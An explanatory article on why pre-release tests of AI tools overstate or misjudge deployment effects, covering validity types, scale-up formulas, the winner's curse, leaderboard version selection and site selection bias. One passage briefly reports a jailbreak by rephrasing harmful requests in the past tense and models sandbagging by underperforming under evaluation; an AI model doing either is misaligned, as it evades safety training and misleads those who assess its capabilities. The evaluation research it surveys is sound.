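# Why small-scale tests of AI systems can fail to predict what happens in wide deployment

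## What a small study measures and what a deployment asks

Before an AI system is widely released, someone usually tests it on a small scale. Developers run it on a fixed set of questions, researchers lend it to a few hundred volunteers, or a company tries it in one office for some months. Managers and regulators then use the result to infer the deployment effect, which is the average difference the system makes in wide, ordinary use. This inference goes wrong often enough that there is a research literature on it, most of it about schooling, health care and social programmes, where governments have adopted schemes after a good trial and then seen smaller benefits than the trial led them to expect.

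Suppose a hospital is choosing software, and a trial has shown that doctors finish their documentation sooner when they get patient summaries from a large language model (a system that learns from text to produce text). Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) use this case in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* and point out that saving time is an efficiency benefit, which leaves open whether the summaries keep their clinical meaning. A summary can read well even if it turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy" or omits a test that is still pending. They cite Williams and colleagues (2025), who checked summaries of 100 emergency-department visits by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and found that 42% contained invented statements and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. The hospital has to decide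 whether the software is safe for its patients, but the trial measured only how long documentation took. The trial also didn't include the hospital's own doctors, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the contract starts.

### The usual tests and what they hold fixed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers run on an AI system, usually without human users. The questions, their wording and the marking stay the same when the system changes, so benchmarks are easy to repeat and convenient for ranking systems. In a laboratory trial, people do use the system, but the researchers choose the participants, the task, the time limit and the instructions.

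In an A/B test, a company randomly splits the users of a live product into two groups, shows each group a different version, and compares logged outcomes such as clicks or completed orders. The users and setting are real, but the test measures only what the logs capture, may last only days or weeks, and takes place while the rest of the market carries on as before. A pilot is a limited trial of a system in a real setting before a decision on wide use. It involves real work and real colleagues, but only at sites that agreed to take part, often with the supplier's staff close by and sometimes without a comparison group.

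A randomised controlled trial (RCT) is a study that randomly assigns an intervention, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the intervention. An A/B test is an RCT, and a laboratory trial or a pilot can be one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes RCTs from benchmarks by what they measure. A benchmark scores a model's output against a fixed test set, whereas an RCT of an AI system gives some people access and others none, then measures their performance, behaviour or wellbeing.

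An RCT estimates a treatment effect, which is the difference between an outcome with an intervention and what that outcome would have been without it. If Y(1) is a doctor's documentation time on a given day with the tool, and Y(0) is the same doctor's time that day without it, the effect on that doctor is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare the averages of two groups.

Writers on AI often say "uplift" where they mean treatment effect, but uplift implies an improvement, and a treatment effect can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents conflicting uses of the word among the main organisations. The research institute RAND means any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help that a malicious user might get with a harmful task, and OpenAI has used the word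 for differences between versions of a model. Two "uplift" figures may therefore measure different things.

### Four kinds of validity

Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957, and he and Cook extended the pair to four kinds in 1979. The version in general use today comes from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments. They define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, and they insist that it is a property of conclusions, not of designs or methods. The same trial can therefore support a sound claim about documentation time and an unsound one about safety.

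Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly. With thirty doctors, a saving of four minutes may be luck. If the saving is real, internal validity concerns whether the tool caused it. Perhaps the wards with the tool also took on more clerks that month. Construct validity concerns whether researchers' labels match what they studied. They may count minutes and speak of "efficiency", or recruit first-year trainees and speak of "doctors". External validity concerns whether the causal relation holds for other people and settings, such as a rural clinic, and for other variants of the treatment, such as next year's model, or of the outcome measure.

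Reichardt argued in 2008 that construct and external validity are the same thing in this system, but *The Campbellian construct validity* (2024) argues that he was mistaken. The difference matters in practice for a hospital. If minutes are the wrong measure of safety, repeating the trial in fifty more hospitals will not help, because all fifty will measure minutes too.

Random assignment does most of its work on internal validity, and a line of algebra shows why. The difference between the average outcome of the users and that of the non-users splits into two parts:

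difference between the groups = average effect on the users + difference the groups would have shown anyway

When doctors choose whether to try the tool, the last part may be large, because those who were already quick with computers may volunteer first. Random assignment makes that part zero on average over many repetitions of the trial. This leaves the average effect on the people in the study, on the outcome the researchers measured, under the conditions of that month. The equation does not cover people outside the study or what the outcome means, so randomising cannot establish external or construct validity.

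Even internal validity is not guaranteed. Shadish and colleagues list ways a randomised experiment can mislead: participants may drop out of one group more than the other, the sample may be too small to detect the effect, or the analyst may use the wrong statistics. In a trial of AI, members of the comparison group can also open a chatbot on their phones, and the supplier can update the model halfway through.

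Protecting one kind of validity may also weaken another. Shadish and colleagues observe that randomising often helps internal validity but hampers external validity. A more varied group of participants improves external validity but makes the estimate noisier. Strict standardisation makes it clear what the treatment was, but makes the treatment less like what happens in an ordinary workplace.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

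Medicine has had terms for this difference since 1967, when Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory from pragmatic trials. An explanatory trial measures efficacy, a treatment's effect under ideal conditions, while a pragmatic trial measures effectiveness, its effect in routine practice. According to *The value of the pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary wheel*, explanatory trials usually recruit a narrow range of patients who are likely to respond, control the treatment closely and follow patients up intensively, whereas pragmatic trials usually admit patients with other illnesses and let doctors use the treatment flexibly.

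The comparison can also change. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells Schwartz and Lellouch's example of a drug that cancer patients take for 30 days to make their tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy. In the explanatory trial, the comparison group waits 30 days or takes a placebo before radiotherapy, so the drug is the only difference. In the pragmatic trial, the comparison group has radiotherapy at once, as it would in a normal clinic. The drug could succeed in the explanatory trial but fail in the pragmatic one if the month's delay does more harm than the drug does good. Similarly, a study of a new AI assistant can compare it with no AI at all or with whatever tools the staff already use.

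A tool's average benefit also depends on how many people use it. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* defines efficacy as the effect among people who follow the protocol and effectiveness as the effect among everyone offered the intervention. If four in ten doctors with a licence for a tool use it, and it saves those doctors ten minutes a shift, the average saving across all doctors with a licence is four minutes. A hospital that pays per licence needs the four-minute average.

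Most trials mix features of both types. *The Concept of Clinical Economics and its Relation with Effectiveness* allows that effectiveness may be higher than efficacy, because in practice doctors and patients choose a treatment where it suits them. A benchmark fits neither type. It has no patients, users or comparison group, so even a perfect score is not yet evidence of efficacy in the medical sense.

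### A model of the gap

In *What Can We Learn From Experiments?*, the economists Al-Ubaydli and List and the surgeon Suskind consider a researcher who finds an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between people. They ask whether a city, state or country should expect the same effect. They use the common term "voltage drop" for cases where the effect shrinks substantially at the larger scale.

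Their fuller treatment is a formal model. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, start from the net effect of a programme on one person, called i:

τᵢ = f(w, b, q) · T + αXᵢ − Pᵢ − M

T is the part of the benefit that everybody shares. The function f adjusts T for three things that vary with the number of people in the programme: spillovers among the people treated (w), spillovers from them to the comparison group (b), and the quality of delivery (q). A spillover is the effect of one person's use on other people's outcomes. Spillovers can raise the benefit, as when a mobile phone becomes more useful because more people own one, or lower it, as when more students get coaching to reach the top 5% and they cannot all succeed. Xᵢ is what makes person i gain more or less than the average, and α sets how much these differences matter. P is the cost of getting the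 person to take part and stay, and M is the cost of delivery.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that if the effort per person stays the same, delivery quality never improves as numbers grow, because a bigger operation makes more mistakes. The second is that people who stand to gain more are cheaper to recruit. The paper cites evidence from medical trials for the second assumption.

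The scale-up effect, Δ, is the average net effect, τ, across the whole population in wide use minus the figure the study reported. This difference expands into six terms.

Δ = δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃ − δ₄ + δ₅ − δ₆

| Term | What it stands for | Sign in the formula | It lowers the result in wide use when |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Change in the shared benefit, from spillovers and delivery quality | + | delivery gets worse, or users get in one another's way |
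| δ₂ | Extra benefit to the study's participants compared with the average person | − | the participants gained unusually much |
| δ₃ | Estimation error | − | chance pushed the study's figure up |
| δ₄ | Change in the general cost of securing each participant | − | enrolment costs more per head at scale |
| δ₅ | Participants' own cost of taking part, compared with the average person's | + | the participants were unusually cheap to recruit, which makes δ₅ negative |
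| δ₆ | Change in the cost of delivery per person | − | delivery costs more per head at scale |

The third column shows only the sign in front of each term. Each δ can itself be positive or negative, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues stress that nobody knows which in advance. The terms may cancel, or they may add up to a positive Δ, in which case the study was too pessimistic. The researchers suspect that some of the pessimism about scaling comes from looking at only part of the problem. For instance, bulk purchasing and mass advertising can lower the cost per person, and a network can become more useful as more people join.

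The paper uses "voltage effect" for the benefit side only, leaving out the three cost terms. By the formula above, the voltage effect is δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃, although the paper prints plus signs in that one line, which contradicts its own decomposition. The formula and the text also disagree about spillovers to the comparison group. Read literally, the formula implies that a helpful spillover reduces the effect at scale, while the text expects a larger effect. The text's version makes more sense, because if untreated children learn from treated neighbours, the difference between the two groups understates what the programme did for both.

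Suppose a group of clinics pilots an AI tool for writing referral letters, and the letters score 12 points higher on a quality scale. Of these, 3 points are due to chance (δ₃ = 3), and 2 come from the unusually keen staff at the clinics that volunteered (δ₂ = 2). When the whole health service adopts the tool, hurried training and missing technical support lower the gain by another 3 points (δ₁ = −3). Ignoring costs, Δ = −3 − 2 − 3 = −8, so the deployment effect is 4 points, a third of the gain measured in the pilot.

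Different follow-up tests would reveal different losses. If the same clinics repeated the pilot, the 3 points of luck would on average disappear, leaving a result of about 9. A repeat in clinics drawn at random from the whole service, with the same careful support, would give about 7. The figure would fall to 4 only under ordinary delivery. A manager who hears that a second pilot "confirmed" the result therefore needs to know where it took place and who supported it. Now suppose the letters are easier to process when every clinic uses the same format, and that this adds 9 points. Then δ₁ becomes +6, Δ is 6 − 2 − 3 = +1, and the tool does slightly better in wide use than in the pilot, even though all three original faults remain.

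The decomposition can hardly be wrong because it is a piece of accounting, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone measures its terms. The 2019 paper does not estimate them and calls on other researchers to do so. The terms are also less separate in practice than the formula suggests. The formula adds personal differences independently of delivery quality, although keen staff probably cope best with poor training. A single cause can also affect different terms. When California cut class sizes across the state, it needed many more teachers and could either pay more to keep up their quality (a cost, δ₆) or accept less experienced ones (a loss of benefit, δ₁).

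### What the model omits for AI

The formula uses the same shared benefit, T, for the study and for wide use. That is reasonable for a vaccine or a reading course, but an AI product changes when its supplier updates the model, rewrites its standing instructions or adds a tool, which may happen during the study or after it. If the shared benefit moves from T to a new value T′, the formula needs a seventh term, f(w, b, q) · (T′ − T), with f at its wide-use value. The term will be positive if the new version suits the task better and negative if the update breaks something users relied on. A trial of the old version gives no information about which will happen. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to hold the model version constant during a trial, and readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration rather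 than about AI in general. Holding the version constant protects internal validity, but the trial may then describe a product no longer on sale.

The model also leaves out inputs. It averages over people who each receive more or less the same treatment, but with a chatbot the treatment depends on what the person types, which has no limit. Averaging over requests requires some account of which requests will come and how often. Mukundan and colleagues argue that nobody has a warranted account for open-ended conversation, because each input depends on the user's choices, the system's earlier replies, the interface and the surrounding work. Evaluators can always assume a probability distribution, but real users need not follow it. The paper concludes that a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee for the intended use when no one can justify the assumed mix of requests. It does accept that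 a narrow, well-defined workflow may permit a defensible estimate. Such an estimate is much easier to defend for a tool that only writes referral letters than for a general assistant that also answers any question a patient asks.

The most widely endorsed statement of this problem for general-purpose AI is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They attribute this gap to three limits of present testing. First, many benchmarks lack construct validity, which means they do not measure the ability they claim to measure. For instance, a model can reach the right option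 in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Second, external validity is limited because high scores do not dependably carry over to real use. In one medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, though without a rate it is unclear how common these answers were. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a system can fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

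Bengio and colleagues write that test results "often" seem to overstate practical usefulness because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. Tests can also understate dangerous abilities. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. A developer who took such a score at face value would release a system more capable than the test had indicated.

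## Chance and selective reporting inflate early results

Estimation error (δ₃) is the only term in the formula for the scale-up effect that can make a result fall even when a second study copies the first exactly. In any single study, chance is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. These errors would roughly cancel across many studies if everyone used all the results, but managers, editors and developers mostly act on the good ones. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse.

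### Why the best of many results is too high

Suppose 20 hospitals each pilot a different AI tool for discharge letters, and every tool truly raises the letters' quality score by 2 points. Each pilot has a standard error of 3 points, so chance typically shifts its result by about 3 points in either direction. Nearly all the results will fall between −4 and 8. The health ministry then buys the tool with the highest result.

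The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the centre. The ministry can therefore expect the winning pilot to show a gain of about 2 + 1.87 × 3 = 7.6 points, of which 5.6 are due to luck. If the same hospital repeats the pilot with new patients, the expected result is 2 points. An official who sees 7.6 followed by 2 may look for a cause, such as tired staff, although neither the tool nor the hospital has changed. The winning figure rises slowly with the number of pilots, averaging 5.5 points for the best of 5 and 8.7 for the best of 50.

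Picking the highest result causes the overstatement, even if all 20 hospitals measured honestly and well. It would disappear if the ministry averaged all 20 results.

If the tools differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average as well as lucky. *Valuing Winners* (2026) sets out several definitions from the literature of how much the winning result overstates the effect. Suppose tool A truly adds 4 points and tool B adds 3, but B wins with a result of 6. That result is 2 points above the true effect of the best tool, A, and 3 points above the true effect of B. The ministry will deploy B, so it needs the 3-point figure to forecast the deployment effect.

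### Low power makes the overstatement worse

Journals and companies often keep every statistically significant result, meaning one further from zero than chance alone would usually produce. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors. A study's power is its chance of passing this threshold when the effect is real.

In the hospital pilots the threshold is 1.96 × 3, or 5.9 points. The true effect is only 2, so a pilot can pass only by showing almost three times the truth. Larger pilots have smaller standard errors and need less luck. For a true effect of 2 points, and counting only results in the right direction, the figures are:

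| Participants per pilot | Standard error | Power | Average result among pilots that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 3 | 10% | 7.3 |
| 9 times as many | 1 | 52% | 2.8 |
| 36 times as many | 0.5 | 98% | 2.0 |

*Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, an Amazon paper by Kessler, proves that the bias always falls as power rises and approaches zero as power approaches 100%. It also shows that when power is below 50%, selection causes the 95% confidence intervals to contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. For the smallest pilots in the table, the figure is about 75%.

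Low power also makes it less likely that a significant result reflects any real effect. The probability that it does is the post-study probability:

post-study probability = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

The prior is the share of tested ideas that work. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas work, and 5% of useless ideas pass the test by luck. With 80% power, an average of 8 good ideas and 4.5 useless ones pass, so the post-study probability, the chance that an idea that passed works, is 8/12.5, or 64%. With 10% power, an average of only 1 good idea passes along with the same 4.5 useless ones, and the probability drops to 18%. A second independent success raises the 64% to about 97%, but the 18% only to about 31%.

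### Correcting an estimate by shrinkage

A buyer who knows how similar tools have performed can correct a striking result by moving it towards their average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected estimate = m + w × (measured estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average effect of similar tools, τ is the standard deviation of their true effects, and σ is the standard error of the new study. The weight w is close to 1 when the study is precise and close to 0 when it is noisy.

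Suppose similar tools add 2 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a pilot with a standard error of 3 shows a gain of 8 points. The pilot's weight is then w = 2.25 / (2.25 + 9) = 0.2, and the corrected estimate is 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 points. If a larger pilot with a standard error of 1 showed the same gain, its weight would be 0.69 and the corrected estimate would be about 6.2 points.

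The correction depends on a fair record of similar tools. If the buyer takes m from published successes, m will be too high. Unreported repeat tests cause a further problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. When a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass, shrinkage with a well-chosen m and τ is enough. When it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the tests that passed, the analyst must also model the selection. A supplier who pilots one tool at 20 sites and shows a buyer only the best result is in the second case, and the buyer needs to know about the other 19 pilots.

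### Nudges in journals and in government

Complete records of trials are rare in social policy, but two US government teams kept them. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. Both design nudges, such as reminders or simpler letters, which make small changes to how an agency presents a choice without new rules or significant financial incentives. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared all the trials the two teams had run with trials in academic journals.

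In the working paper of the same title, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) made the samples comparable by applying the same rules to both. From the 165 trials the two teams had run between 2015 and July 2019, the researchers kept the 126 that assigned people at random, had a clear control group, used no financial incentives, measured a yes-or-no outcome and did not change a default option. They kept 26 trials from two earlier reviews of the academic literature.

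| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect the median nudge trial could detect with 80% power | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

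An agency that relied on the journals would have expected about six times the effect that the government teams measured. The bottom rows of the table help explain why. Most of the academic trials were so small that they could reliably detect only large effects, and researchers or journals mostly dropped the trials that found no significant effect. DellaVigna and Linos looked at the most significant nudge in each academic paper and found that nine were just above the significance threshold and only two were just below it. They estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being published.

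The academic trials with less statistical power also reported larger effects. When the smallest effect a trial could detect was one percentage point larger, the reported effect was about one point larger too. The government trials showed little sign of this pattern. Academics had written up 16 of the 126 government trials as papers, and significant results were over-represented among those too, but this selection caused much less bias because the trials were large and their results varied less.

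According to a model in the 2022 article that accounts for statistical power, selective publication and the features of the nudges, about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 percentage points, comes from selective publication made worse by low power. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. The academic trials more often used personal contact or changed how options were laid out, while the government teams mostly simplified letters and emails. The academic trials also dealt more often with health and environmental choices, and the government trials with unpaid bills and benefit applications.

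The 70% figure depends on the statistical model. In the 2020 version, power and selective publication could account for the whole gap, but the features of the nudges and trials could account for two thirds of it when power was left out. The explanations overlap because trials of face-to-face nudges tend to have small samples, and those nudges may also work better. The researchers could more confidently rule out academic involvement as the cause, because the federal trials in which academics took part raised take-up by 1.0 point, while the city team's trials, which had no academic involvement, raised it by 1.7.

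The comparison is not a clean test of scaling up a programme, because no agency repeated a particular published nudge on a larger population. The two averages describe different nudges, aimed at different people and behaviours. Staff in the government teams also said that institutional constraints had kept their designs further from what they wanted. Some published nudges may have large effects because they are good ideas that would work again, and DellaVigna and Linos acknowledge they cannot measure how much of the selection favoured good ideas and how much favoured lucky results. They regard 1.4 points as a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because an agency that tests several nudges can adopt the best one.

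The results of nudge trials also vary for reasons other than luck. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) draws on 123 trials from reviews of nudge research and on large trials of messages about COVID-19 vaccination, and documents systematic reasons why nudges work better in some settings than in others. A buyer should therefore shrink a result towards the average for similar nudges, since the average for all nudges may be a poor guide.

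### A/B tests in technology companies

Online companies can measure the winner's curse more directly because they run thousands of A/B tests and keep the results of the ones that fail. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) used 1,026 experiments by one product team. They randomly split each experiment's users in half, treating the first half as the original study and the second as a repeat, and selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half. About 103 experiments would pass that threshold even if none of the changes had any effect.

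In the selected experiments, estimates from the first half of users overstated the effects, whether positive or negative, compared with estimates from the second half. Users were split at random, and the product and dates were the same for both halves, so selection is the only plausible explanation for such a consistent difference. The bias was larger in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. Even millions of users can be too few because the changes that companies test on a mature product often have tiny effects, and statistical power depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. Very large effects needed little correction.

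Kessler applied shrinkage to A/B tests that Amazon ran in 2023. For the features that met the launch criteria, the shrunken estimates added up to 41% of the total measured gains. The correction also changed the ranking of teams. One product group's share of the total rose by about 40% and another's fell by about half, so a company that allocated staff by the uncorrected figures would have favoured the wrong groups. Kessler did not repeat the tests, so the accuracy of the 41% figure depends on his assumption about how true effects vary. In his simulations, the corrected total was generally closer to the truth than the raw total, but it was less accurate when he understated the variance of the true effects by a factor of more than four.

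Mudd and colleagues at Meta checked estimates from 167 experiments against repeats that the company had run with the same change and new participants. On average, the unadjusted estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.28 thousandths. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error to 1.12 thousandths, and the researchers' own version, which shrinks very large effects less, reduced it to 1.01, about a fifth below the unadjusted figure. Even a perfect estimate would have differed somewhat from the repeat result, because chance affects the repeats too.

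*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the total of past winners' measured gains can remain too high even with an infinite number of experiments. Each launched feature's gain is overstated, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

### Choosing a model version for a leaderboard

AI developers often have to choose which of several versions of a new model to release. Many have tested candidates on Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from who beat whom. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their direct comparisons, and one that leads by 10 points wins about 51%.

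In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. If a developer publishes the highest of many scores, that score will on average be too high because of the winner's curse.

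The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. In their live tests, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

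LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. Its own simulation, based on Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed up picking a version because it is truly better, which the note considers a proper use of a benchmark, with picking one because its score was lucky.

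The operators' figure for the part due to luck is more believable because it reflects the number of votes that models receive. It also fits the live test, where the identical copies had intervals of roughly ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, and the excess would shrink as votes accumulated. An excess of 21 points is enough to move a model past several close competitors, but it is far less than 100 points.

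The operators' defence of picking the better version holds only if the developer then releases that version. In April 2025 Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference, and announced that they would test the publicly downloadable version separately. Fresh votes on the experimental version would have corrected any luck in its score but given users no information about the model they could download.

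The site has since adopted a partial remedy. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several versions privately, but if they release one, its score stays "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after the release. These votes serve the same purpose as repeating the winning pilot. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further and publish the score of every version tested. The policy still lets developers withdraw an unreleased model and get its results privately, so readers cannot see how many versions lost.

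### Small trials of AI tools

A hospital that tests an AI tool on its own staff does not have millions of votes or users to draw on. Suppose 44 doctors take part, half of them with the tool, and their daily documentation times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The standard error of the difference is then about 3 minutes, as in the pilots above. If the doctors with the tool finish 7 minutes sooner, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 minutes. The result is statistically significant, and the supplier will probably advertise the 7 minutes. If similar tools save 2 minutes on average and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, shrinking the estimate toward that average reduces it to about 3 minutes.

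Hospitals can also test many outcomes in one trial, which gives them more chances to find a significant result. Deng and colleagues warn that even experts often check many outcomes and groups of users and keep only the significant results. They add that stopping a test as soon as the results look good creates the same bias. A hospital that compares ten outcomes in five departments makes 50 comparisons. If the tool has no effect, two or three of them will be significant on average at the usual 5% threshold.

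A small trial can also make a useful tool look useless. If the true saving is 2 minutes, about nine in ten trials of this size will show no significant benefit, and a hospital may drop the tool because it mistakes that result for evidence of no benefit. A trial would need about 390 doctors in each group to have 80% power to detect a 2-minute saving. If the trial of 44 doctors showed a saving of 1 minute, the confidence interval would run from about −5 to 7 minutes, so the tool could save a worthwhile amount of time or slow doctors down.

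## Participants and sites that differ from the eventual users

A larger trial reduces chance error, but it does not correct for participants who differ from the eventual users. If the participants benefit more from a tool than the eventual users will, a trial of ten thousand will overstate the benefit by as much on average as a trial of a hundred, but with a narrower confidence interval. This difference in benefit is the term δ₂ in the formula for the scale-up effect.

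### When the mix of users changes

In statistics, a moderator is a feature of people or settings that changes the size of an effect. Suppose a company pilots an AI assistant in a call centre, and novices handle 30% more calls per hour with it while experts handle no more than before. The pilot takes place in a new office where 80% of the staff are novices, so the average gain is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% = 24%. That figure is correct for the new office, but only 30% of staff in the company as a whole are novices, so the average gain there will be 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 0% = 9%.

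A pilot can also make a tool look less useful than it would be in wide deployment. If the company had run the pilot in an office full of experts, it might have rejected a tool that would have helped its newer staff.

An analyst who knows the effect in each group can correct the forecast by reweighting:

target effect = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

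The effects for novices and experts come from the pilot, and each group's share of the workforce comes from the company's staff records. Weighting each participant gives the same result as averaging the two effects by those shares. Novices make up 80% of the pilot but 30% of the company, so each novice gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each expert gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. In a pilot of 100 people, the results from the 20 experts account for 70% of the corrected estimate. If results vary equally within each group, the standard error rises by about 60%, and the pilot is only as informative as one with 39 people in the right proportions.

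The weights also have to match the question. The 9% average gives every member of staff equal weight. If experts normally handle twice as many calls as novices, the company's total number of calls rises by only about 5%, because the people who speed up do a smaller share of the work.

Reweighting works only under certain conditions, which *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) states formally. One condition, external overlap, is that every group in the target population also appears in the study. If the pilot had included no experts, the company would know only that novices contribute 9 points to the average. If the effect on experts could range from a 20% loss to a 30% gain, the overall effect could be anywhere from −5% to 30%.

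The other condition, external unconfoundedness, is that participants and eventual users with the same measured features gain equally on average. The analyst must therefore have measured every moderator that differs between the two groups. If the novices in the pilot volunteered because they liked computers, other novices might gain only 15%. The formula would still give 9%, but the true figure would be 4.5%, and the pilot's data would not reveal the mistake.

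### Which differences to adjust for

The analyst must choose which features to include in the formula, and adding more does not always help. *External Validity* (2014), by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, addresses this problem and uses the word "transport" for carrying a result from one population to another. In their method, the analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and marks every point where the two populations may differ. A set of rules then determines whether a forecast is possible and, if so, which trial results to combine with which facts about the target population.

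If the populations differ in experience, and experience changes the gain, the rules lead to the reweighting formula. But suppose half the staff are novices both in the pilot office and in the rest of the company, so the average gain is 15% in both. In the pilot office, the experts hold the title "senior" and the novices do not. Elsewhere the company promotes people sooner, and 80% of the staff are "senior". An analyst who reweights by job title will forecast 0.2 × 30% = 6%, although the unadjusted 15% was correct. Title predicted the gain in the pilot only because it was linked to experience, and that link is weaker elsewhere.

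Weighting test results to match the eventual users raises a different problem when the weights depend on something the tool itself changes, such as hours of use. People who use the assistant for many hours may gain more from it, but nobody in the rest of the company uses it yet. The weights should reflect how many hours other employees would use it once they had it, which someone has to measure or guess.

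Pearl and Bareinboim's method makes an analyst's assumptions visible but cannot prove them. An analyst who leaves a mark off the diagram is claiming that the populations are alike in that respect, and the trial alone cannot confirm this.

### Early and late sites in the Opower energy trials

Measuring how far early sites mislead requires many good trials of the same treatment, and the US company Opower provided them. It mails households a Home Energy Report, a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in houses of similar size and suggests ways to save. Electric utilities pay for the programme, and nearly every utility ran it as an RCT because it could easily leave a random group of households off the mailing list. By February 2013 there were 111 trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households.

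Allcott used data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101. The circumstances favoured a good forecast. The ten sites were spread around the country, the letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year. Allcott also had data on features such as income, house size and heating, and could adjust for those that changed the effect.

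The forecasts were still too high. Households at the later sites reduced their electricity use by 1.26% on average. Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones overstated this saving by 0.41 percentage points, or about a third, and a regression adjustment overstated it by 0.66 points, or about half. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's electricity savings by $560 million to $920 million.

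The regression adjustment made the forecast less accurate. At the early sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others. Only 12% of the early households had electric heating, compared with 36% of the later ones, so the adjustment raised the forecast. The actual savings were lower because the later sites differed in other ways the household data did not capture. Across individual sites, Allcott found no correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

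Part of the decline came from the order in which utilities chose customers. Many started with those who used a lot of electricity, because they have more to cut and the comparison with neighbours pushes them to use less. When the letters worked, the utilities extended them to other customers. Mostly for this reason, each new site at the same utility saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

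The utilities that joined early also differed from those that joined late. Utilities in areas with higher incomes and stronger environmental views were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more to the letters. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown good results or states had set stricter conservation targets. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they took less notice of letters from the utility. Utility size worked in the opposite direction. Larger utilities were more likely to join early, but their customers seem to have responded less, possibly because people in cities are less likely to know their neighbours.

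Little of this selection between utilities was deliberate. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, and neither side knew how the effect would vary. Sites that started a year later saved 0.17 percentage points less on average, and the utility features that Allcott measured explained just under a third of this decline. So even with 111 trials, an analyst could not be sure that a forecast for the whole country was unbiased. In Allcott's simulations, a modest number of sites drawn at random from the 111 predicted the overall average better than the same number of early adopters.

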